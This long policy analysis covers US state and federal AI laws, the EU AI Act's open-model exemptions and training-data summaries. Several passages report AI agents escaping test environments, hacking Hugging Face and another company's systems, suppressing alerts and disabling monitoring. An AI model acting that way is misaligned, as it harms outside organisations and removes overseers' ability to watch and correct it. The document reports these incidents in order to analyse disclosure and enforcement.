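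AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

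The first compulsory audits in Illinois will therefore start a year before California's register has to open.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress could pre-empt all of these state laws, since federal law prevails over conflicting state law, but it has not done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

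The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast points out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law.

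The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If a federal law required developers to report incidents within seven days, for example, it would override California's 15-day rule but not New York's stricter 72-hour rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes.

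Industry groups prefer a single standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, argued that conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. But the frontier laws mostly spare small businesses, and the three states have copied much of each other's text, so his argument is weaker for these laws than for state AI laws in general. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

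SB 53 already allows some coordination with federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then meets the state's reporting requirement.

### Voluntary promises

Before these laws, developers mostly disclosed safety information in model cards and system cards. A system card is like a model card but usually also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. Developers decide what to test and how much to report. California and Illinois now let developers put the required information in these cards. Companies therefore don't have to write a second document, but readers have a harder time telling which parts the law required.

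At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They could withhold details from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but were then expected to share those details with trusted bodies such as their own governments. The commitments have no penalties. SB 53 made much the same promise a legal requirement for large developers in California, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

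President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. These terms go further than SB 53, which doesn't require an auditor.

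### One release under two laws

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish its weights on 1 March 2027. It has signed the EU Code of Practice. Its duties in Europe and California would run roughly as follows:

1. **Planning.** The planned training is 20 times the EU threshold and twice California's. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. In California it must already have a safety framework on its website.
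2. **Training and internal use.** Staff begin using early versions of the model. Every three months the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, which the public doesn't see.
3. **Testing.** EU law requires an evaluation that includes adversarial attacks. The company gives the model to outside evaluators, which doesn't yet trigger California's transparency report.
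4. **Reporting to the AI Office.** Under the Code, the company sends its model report, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office can ask questions, but the company doesn't need its approval to proceed.
5. **Release.** On 1 March the company posts the weights, along with the transparency report for California and the training-data summary for the EU.
6. **An incident.** On 10 April the company learns that criminals directed a downloaded copy of the model to alter a European clinic's prescription records, and two patients died. Under the Code it has ten days to tell the AI Office, so its report is due by 20 April. SB 53 requires no report, because two deaths are far below the threshold of 50 and people were directing the attack.

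If the company broke the rules, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million. California could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of the company's revenue.

An outside objection is most useful at the fourth step, when the company can still withhold the weights. At that point the AI Office has the full report, but independent researchers may have nothing. California lets the company wait until release day to publish its report, and a researcher who finds a serious mistake then can only warn people about it.

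### Whether disclosure produces accountability

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that greater transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". This can happen only if reports contain the important facts and somebody can respond to them.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so the report can leave out hostile fine-tuning if the framework doesn't cover it. An open-weight developer could comply by reporting only how its unaltered model behaves. Casper and colleagues found that developers with a free choice have usually left out tests of altered versions.

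SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding, so California could sue one that skipped a promised assessment of a frontier model. This improves on voluntary promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than a specific one. The duty to publish and justify changes should at least make it obvious when a company weakens an existing promise.

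The Illinois audit has a similar limit. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and its own commitments, not whether those commitments are good enough. An audit could still reveal that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run, which readers of a system card cannot discover.

Outside checks may also depend on the company under examination. METR investigated how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the model-hosting website Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the work. METR also relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, and few non-profits could easily pay for that much access themselves. California may eventually have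 to decide whether AB 1405's independence rules allow an auditor to accept this kind of help.

SB 53 also allows developers to redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A full account of how a model helped with a pathogen, for example, could itself be dangerous. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn about them mainly through anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027.

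The attack on Hugging Face also revealed a problem with SB 53's definition of an incident. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the attack did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the break-in caused none of these. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

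California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that it withheld details of the full range of incidents it knew about. In a statement, he called the Hugging Face attack only one of 80 known incidents.

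These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. It complained that the suit singled it out over a difficulty that every major laboratory has identified. Its steps since July include publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

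The suit accuses OpenAI of violating public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than the rules on AI. Bonta seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. He also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could cost the company far more.

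The case gives some support to the claim that disclosure leads to accountability. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so the company's openness helped the state build its case. But other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. A clear duty to report would weaken that incentive, because a secretive company would have to disclose the same incidents as an open one. Regulators would still need a way to discover incidents that companies didn't report, and for now they depend heavily on whistleblowers, victims and the power to demand documents.

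## Exemptions for open models

Some disclosure rules exempt developers who publish their models' weights. A company may have to write technical documentation for a regulator if it keeps a chatbot on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights of an equally capable one.

Supporters of these exemptions argue that open models already supply the required information, since anyone can examine them. They also argue that many open developers are universities, non-profits or volunteers who cannot afford to comply.

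The two reasons support different exemptions. If the first is right, the exemption should cover only information that the release actually supplies, whatever the developer's size. If the second is right, the exemption should depend on what the developer can afford, and a rich company should not be exempt even if it publishes everything.

### The European exemption

The EU AI Act relies mainly on the first reason. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, treat a model as highly transparent if the provider publishes certain things under an open-source licence. Article 53(2) accordingly sets two conditions:

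- The licence must be free and open-source, and let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The provider must publish the weights, information about the model's architecture, and information about how to use it.

The list does not include training data, training code or test results, so an open-weight model can qualify even if its developer keeps all of them secret. A provider that meets both conditions is exempt from three duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

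| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
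| Risk evaluation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. The same would apply to the newer Chinese licences that, according to the House committees, require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

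A licence may require people to credit the original developer and to use the same or comparable terms if they pass the model on. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. A provider may verify users before they download the model, but may not unfairly exclude people, for example because of their country.

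The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if people need paid technical support to make it work. It also does not qualify if the only way to get it is through a website that charges or shows advertisements, or if the provider collects personal data in exchange for access, except for narrow purposes such as security. Optional paid services are allowed. For example, a company can sell support contracts to hospitals as long as a hospital can download and fully use the model without buying one.

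These guidelines set out how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

The copyright policy and training-data summary remain compulsory because, as the recitals state, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. That reasoning is sensible, but the Act doesn't apply it consistently. The technical documentation that open providers can skip also covers information the weights don't reveal, including where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and how much computing and energy the training took. The training-data summary provides only part of this information.

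The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork. Models with systemic risk lose the exemption because the drafters did not think transparency and an open licence were enough to excuse a provider from managing such risks. The recitals list a model's release strategy and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. They also say that early notice to the AI Office is especially important for a planned open-source release, since compliance may be harder to achieve afterwards.

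### The American framework

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme that lets developers give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover, and that the tests used to decide may be classified.

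Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so its reported contents rest on people who spoke anonymously to journalists. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), these sources said that:

- the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
- nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release;
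- during a review, the developer must store the model securely, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

The sources may also have been describing the document from memory. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting said officials had not let people at the meeting scan or photograph it, although companies had commented on an earlier draft. One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one.

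Several news organisations independently reported the exemption. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy. No official confirmed it on the record in this coverage. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, came closest, saying publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that the framework should be "flexible".

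Reports seem to conflict on whether the exemption covers Chinese models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) said the exemption was for open-weight models made by American companies, and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, said the same in its headline. But a Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said officials had told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either.

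The reported definition largely resolves this. If the framework covers only closed models, it excludes every open-weight model, whatever its country of origin. The reports about American models describe part of that exclusion. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), called the framework a way for developers to cooperate before release and said that officials were still separately negotiating any restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

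The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, relaying American press reports, said an exempt model might later face review if its capabilities increased sharply.

The programme is voluntary, so the exemption means only that open developers aren't invited to take part. MacCarthy thinks the programme is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses might face export controls or some other intervention. Open developers might want to be invited. Nolan reports that some don't know whether they could submit a model, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

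### Proposals in Congress and the White House

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models without creating or removing any exemption. Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, introduced it in August 2026, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September. The bill would require the Commerce Department to identify what prevents people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop supportive policies, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

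The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" and publish the results. It would examine censorship, safeguards against misuse, risks to personal data and supply chains, and whether the models could help with weapons. It would then compare their adoption, cost, capabilities and performance with those of qualified American models, meaning models that American persons develop and make available.

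This would give the public useful safety information, but mainly about foreign models. According to the sponsor, the comparison with American models does not cover misuse or weapons, although an American open model could help an attacker just as much as a Chinese one. A *GT Voice* commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the bill a double standard. The objection is fair with respect to risk assessment, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter.

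PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), a bill tracker, lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

In November, the White House and the Treasury were considering a different kind of disclosure, which would apply to a model's users. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, American companies might have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen helps run its customer service. Reuters' sources did not know whether the idea was gaining support. The government had not yet restricted Chinese AI companies, so officials were still looking for ways to discourage use of Chinese open models without testing or banning them.

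### Laws that apply whether or not the weights are public

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply based on measures of size, such as the computing used in training and the developer's revenue, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Two companies of the same size with equally large models must therefore file the same reports, even if one sells access and the other publishes its weights.

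This is more modest than some earlier proposals. *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, criticises California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By their account, the bill would have made open-source developers monitor and control what other people did with their models. Developers cannot do that once people have downloaded their own copies. SB 53 avoids this objection because it mostly requires a developer to report on its own plans, tests and known incidents, which it can do whether or not it has published the weights.

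Rules based on size can still treat open and closed models differently. A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gives away a powerful model might earn far less from it, so the bill might not cover the model even without an exemption for open weights. This gap is less likely under California's rules, which count the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates.

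### A frontier model with secret data

Kimi K3 is a hard case for the first reason. A laboratory with enough computing power can test what an altered version can do, but it can't learn from the weights what Moonshot trained the model on, which dangerous capabilities the company tested for, or what went wrong during development. Moonshot's technical report and model card may answer some of these questions, but the company chooses how much to disclose.

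The second reason doesn't apply to Moonshot either. Bloomberg reported that the company has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. A company with that much computing power has the resources to document its model.

K3 could lose the EU exemption in two ways. Its modified licence might be too restrictive, or its training might have crossed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's guidelines accept a common estimate for the second:

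training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, the first number in the calculation is the weights in use. Outsiders cannot complete the calculation for K3 with confidence, because NVIDIA's catalogue lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed. The total would normally appear in the technical documentation, but a qualifying open provider doesn't have to write that. The Commission can demand the figure, but it has to suspect a problem first or rely on the provider to report itself.

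The reported American framework would exclude K3 no matter how capable it was. Under California's law, Moonshot would face penalties only if it qualified as a large frontier developer, and even then the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

### A small university model

The smaller of the two Swiss Apertus models is a much better fit. It has 8 billion weights and has trained on about 19 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

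6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (19 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

The model's training compute is less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. The team has published the data, code and a technical report, so the public loses little if the team isn't required to write more documentation. Users must accept a use policy before they download the model, but this should not disqualify the model from the exemption if the restrictions are proportionate safety terms.

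The exemption also saves the team relatively little work, because the team has already written most of what the law would require. Without the exemption, it would mainly have to keep the documents up to date and in the form that authorities want. A more concrete saving is that the universities do not have to appoint a representative in the EU, which they would otherwise need because Switzerland is outside it.

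Training the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, on about 17 trillion tokens has taken roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size trained on 24 trillion tokens would cross the threshold and lose the exemption, even if the team published every document and the model was much weaker than the best ones already available. The universities would then have to evaluate risks and report incidents as well as provide documentation. They could argue to the Commission that their model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, but doing so also takes money and expertise.

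In both cases, whether the weights are public is a poor guide to whether an exemption makes sense. A regulator could accept a university's published technical report as the required documentation for a weak model. This would spare the university duplicate work while still requiring Moonshot to provide documentation.

### Whether risk review should cover open weights

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. In August, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test that a contractor had misconfigured. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in letting that decision excuse the company from testing whether 1.2 might do the same. Researchers also reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its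 test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's systems.

His case is stronger for open models than this comparison suggests. A review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. The reported framework provides that review only for models whose developers could still correct a mistake after release.

Because people can remove an open model's guardrails after it is reviewed, reviewers should test altered versions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the model by what those versions can do. Some opponents say that removable guardrails make review pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This is true but understates the difference, since a company can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers, so testing altered versions is a better answer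 to the objection.

MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a review, because a review has little force unless the government can stop their release. Tony Peng, a writer on AI whom he quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people need a site such as Hugging Face to find the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and American law can apply to both. He compares the ban to those on guns and stolen credit cards, which reduce access without ending it.

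Like other controls that rely on data centres, this works better for very large models such as K3 than for ones that run on a home computer. But Peng's objection concerns weights that are already public. An American developer that submits a model for review still has the only copy, so officials could block its release without tracking down downloaded copies. For Chinese developers, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China. He thinks the United States would have more leverage if it made safety review a condition of selling any model in the American market.

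Supporters of the exemption worry more about what review would do to American open developers. The Andreessen Horowitz investors argue that two years of proposed restrictions led American companies to choose closed models, and that Chinese models filled the gap. Their evidence that the proposals caused this shift is thin. Large American developers were already becoming more closed after GPT-2, and selling access to a closed model is a good business with or without regulation. NTIA found the evidence insufficient to settle whether the marginal risks justify restrictions, but the investors write that it found the risks too small to justify them.

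Their concern about cost is more persuasive. If a small company has to delay each release for a month and pay for secure storage, it may give up on open models. This supports a threshold based on capability or resources, with free testing for those who need it, but not an exemption for Meta. Cairncross objected more broadly that a compulsory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials approved it. That objection would apply equally to closed models, so it is no reason to treat open ones differently.

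The exemption may not help the companies it is meant to help. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a small group of dominant closed developers more than it feared Chinese competition. On that view, the exemption is mainly competition policy rather than a response to transparency or to small developers' lack of money.

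Others want safety work and open release to support each other. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Review would then be part of a programme that produces more open models. But the bargain would bind only laboratories that want the protection, and Chinese developers could keep publishing models without joining it.

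## What developers must say about training data

A training-data summary describes the data used to train a model without including the data itself. The EU has required one for new models since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and neither exempts open-weight models.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes several groups that need this information. Rights holders, such as novelists and news publishers, want to know whether a company copied their work so that they can enforce their rights. Privacy authorities want to know whether a developer used personal information from websites or its own customers. Researchers want to study a model's limitations and the harms its data could cause. A business that builds on a model can check whether the data suits its users, for example whether it includes much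 Slovenian.

These readers need different levels of detail. A list of languages may satisfy the business, but a novelist needs to know about particular books.

### The European template

The Commission published its template, a form with three sections, on 24 July 2025. Developers must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so the form also applies to data used for safety training.

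In the first section, the developer identifies itself, its model, and any existing model that it modified. It also describes the languages in the training data, gives the date it last collected data, and picks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold spread), and more than 10 trillion.

The second section covers the sources of the data, and the required detail depends on the source:

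| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages), dates, types of site, and the main domains |
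| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the AI models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A description, for example of digitised books or examples labelled by paid workers |

The third section covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but rights holders can opt out of it, for example by putting instructions for crawlers on their websites. Developers must explain how they respected these opt-outs. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material.

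A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens. Safety-training datasets are far smaller, so the developer would need to give only a general description of them, even if they were public.

For pages it scraped itself, a developer must rank the domains, such as example.com, by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms can list fewer. If D is the number of domains scraped, the number to list is:

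large company: 0.10 × D

small firm: 0.05 × D or 1,000, whichever is lower

After scraping 2 million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 of them and a small firm only 1,000.

This rule has a big gap because it doesn't cover public collections that somebody else scraped. Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free copy of a large part of the web that its makers update periodically. Developers have to name and link to Common Crawl, but they don't have to list any of the domains in it. A reader can look up what Common Crawl copied only if they know which version the developer used.

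Developers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market, on their website and wherever they distribute it. If they later train the model on more data, they normally update the summary every six months. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model describes only the data it added.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must state and justify each gap.

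### The 12 items in California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. It covers generative AI systems that people in the state can use, including free ones, and goes back to releases from January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes what a developer must post on its website:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
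2. how the data serves the purpose of the system;
3. how many data points there are, for which a range is enough;
4. what kinds of data they are;
5. whether they include material protected by intellectual property rights, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate information about groups of consumers;
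9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
10. when the developer collected them, and whether it is still collecting;
11. when it first used them;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

The law requires a "high-level summary" of these topics but does not specify how much detail to include. OpenAI published a single disclosure for all its systems, which lists broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and synthetic data, and gives the start of collection as around 2018. An illustrator could not tell from this whether OpenAI had used her drawings. If a developer named a dataset and gave its collection dates, she would at least know which dataset to check.

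AB 2013 applies to companies of any size. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to Californians may need to publish its own summary.

AB 2013 also has no penalties of its own. An analysis for the state Assembly identified the Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement. The Attorney General is already using that law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and his department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

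### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out three arguments:

- By requiring a summary, the state forces the company to speak, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.
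- Disclosure would destroy the value of trade secrets, so the state would be taking property without compensation.
- The law is so vague that it is unconstitutional.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He also found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not declare the law constitutional.

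The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants "strict scrutiny", under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants a more lenient one because it regards the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and look for sources of bias.

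The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish still applies. The appeal is only about temporary relief, so the case could continue whichever side wins it.

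A broad ruling for xAI on free speech grounds could put the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois at risk, since they also require companies to publish information. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague, or that it takes trade secrets, would probably pose less risk to other laws.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label. Rashkovich works for a legal advocacy group that filed a brief against xAI's suit. The comparison supports the claim that states may demand basic facts about products, but it overstates how much the summaries reveal. A food label names each ingredient, while OpenAI's disclosure is closer to a list of the sources its data came from.

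### What developers have published in Europe

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the EU summaries. It has 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its contact details. A summary scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and each score is multiplied by the importance of the item. The results are combined into one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

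In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found only four from other developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

Many more developers published summaries around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps a running count. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. All six of the companies missing in January have now published at least one, but with mediocre grades:

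| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |

The lab also lists 46 models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. It calls the list preliminary, and some of the omissions may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own if it is a modified version of Luna.

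AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, as of August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so a newspaper could not tell which ones to block. Some answers were too vague to be useful. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page instead of with its model documentation.

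These grades do not show that a developer broke the law, because the researchers took marks off for omitting even fields that the Commission makes optional. They did this to reward developers who volunteer more. But any developer that scrapes the web must name its crawlers and list scraped domains. The lab reports, citing the news site Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

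### Apertus and Phi-4 line by line

The best and worst of the first five summaries differ most where the form calls for specific facts. The table gives their transparency scores from Blankvoort and colleagues' study, along with Microsoft's (2025) answers for Phi-4.

| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 75% | 71% | Between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens of text, about 8% of the data multilingual, collected until June 2024 |
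| Public datasets | 100% | 4% | "Yes", with no dataset named |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% | "Yes" to licensed data; information about other private data is unavailable because of "loss, corruption, or other access limitations" |
| Scraped web pages | 100% | 0% | No such section |
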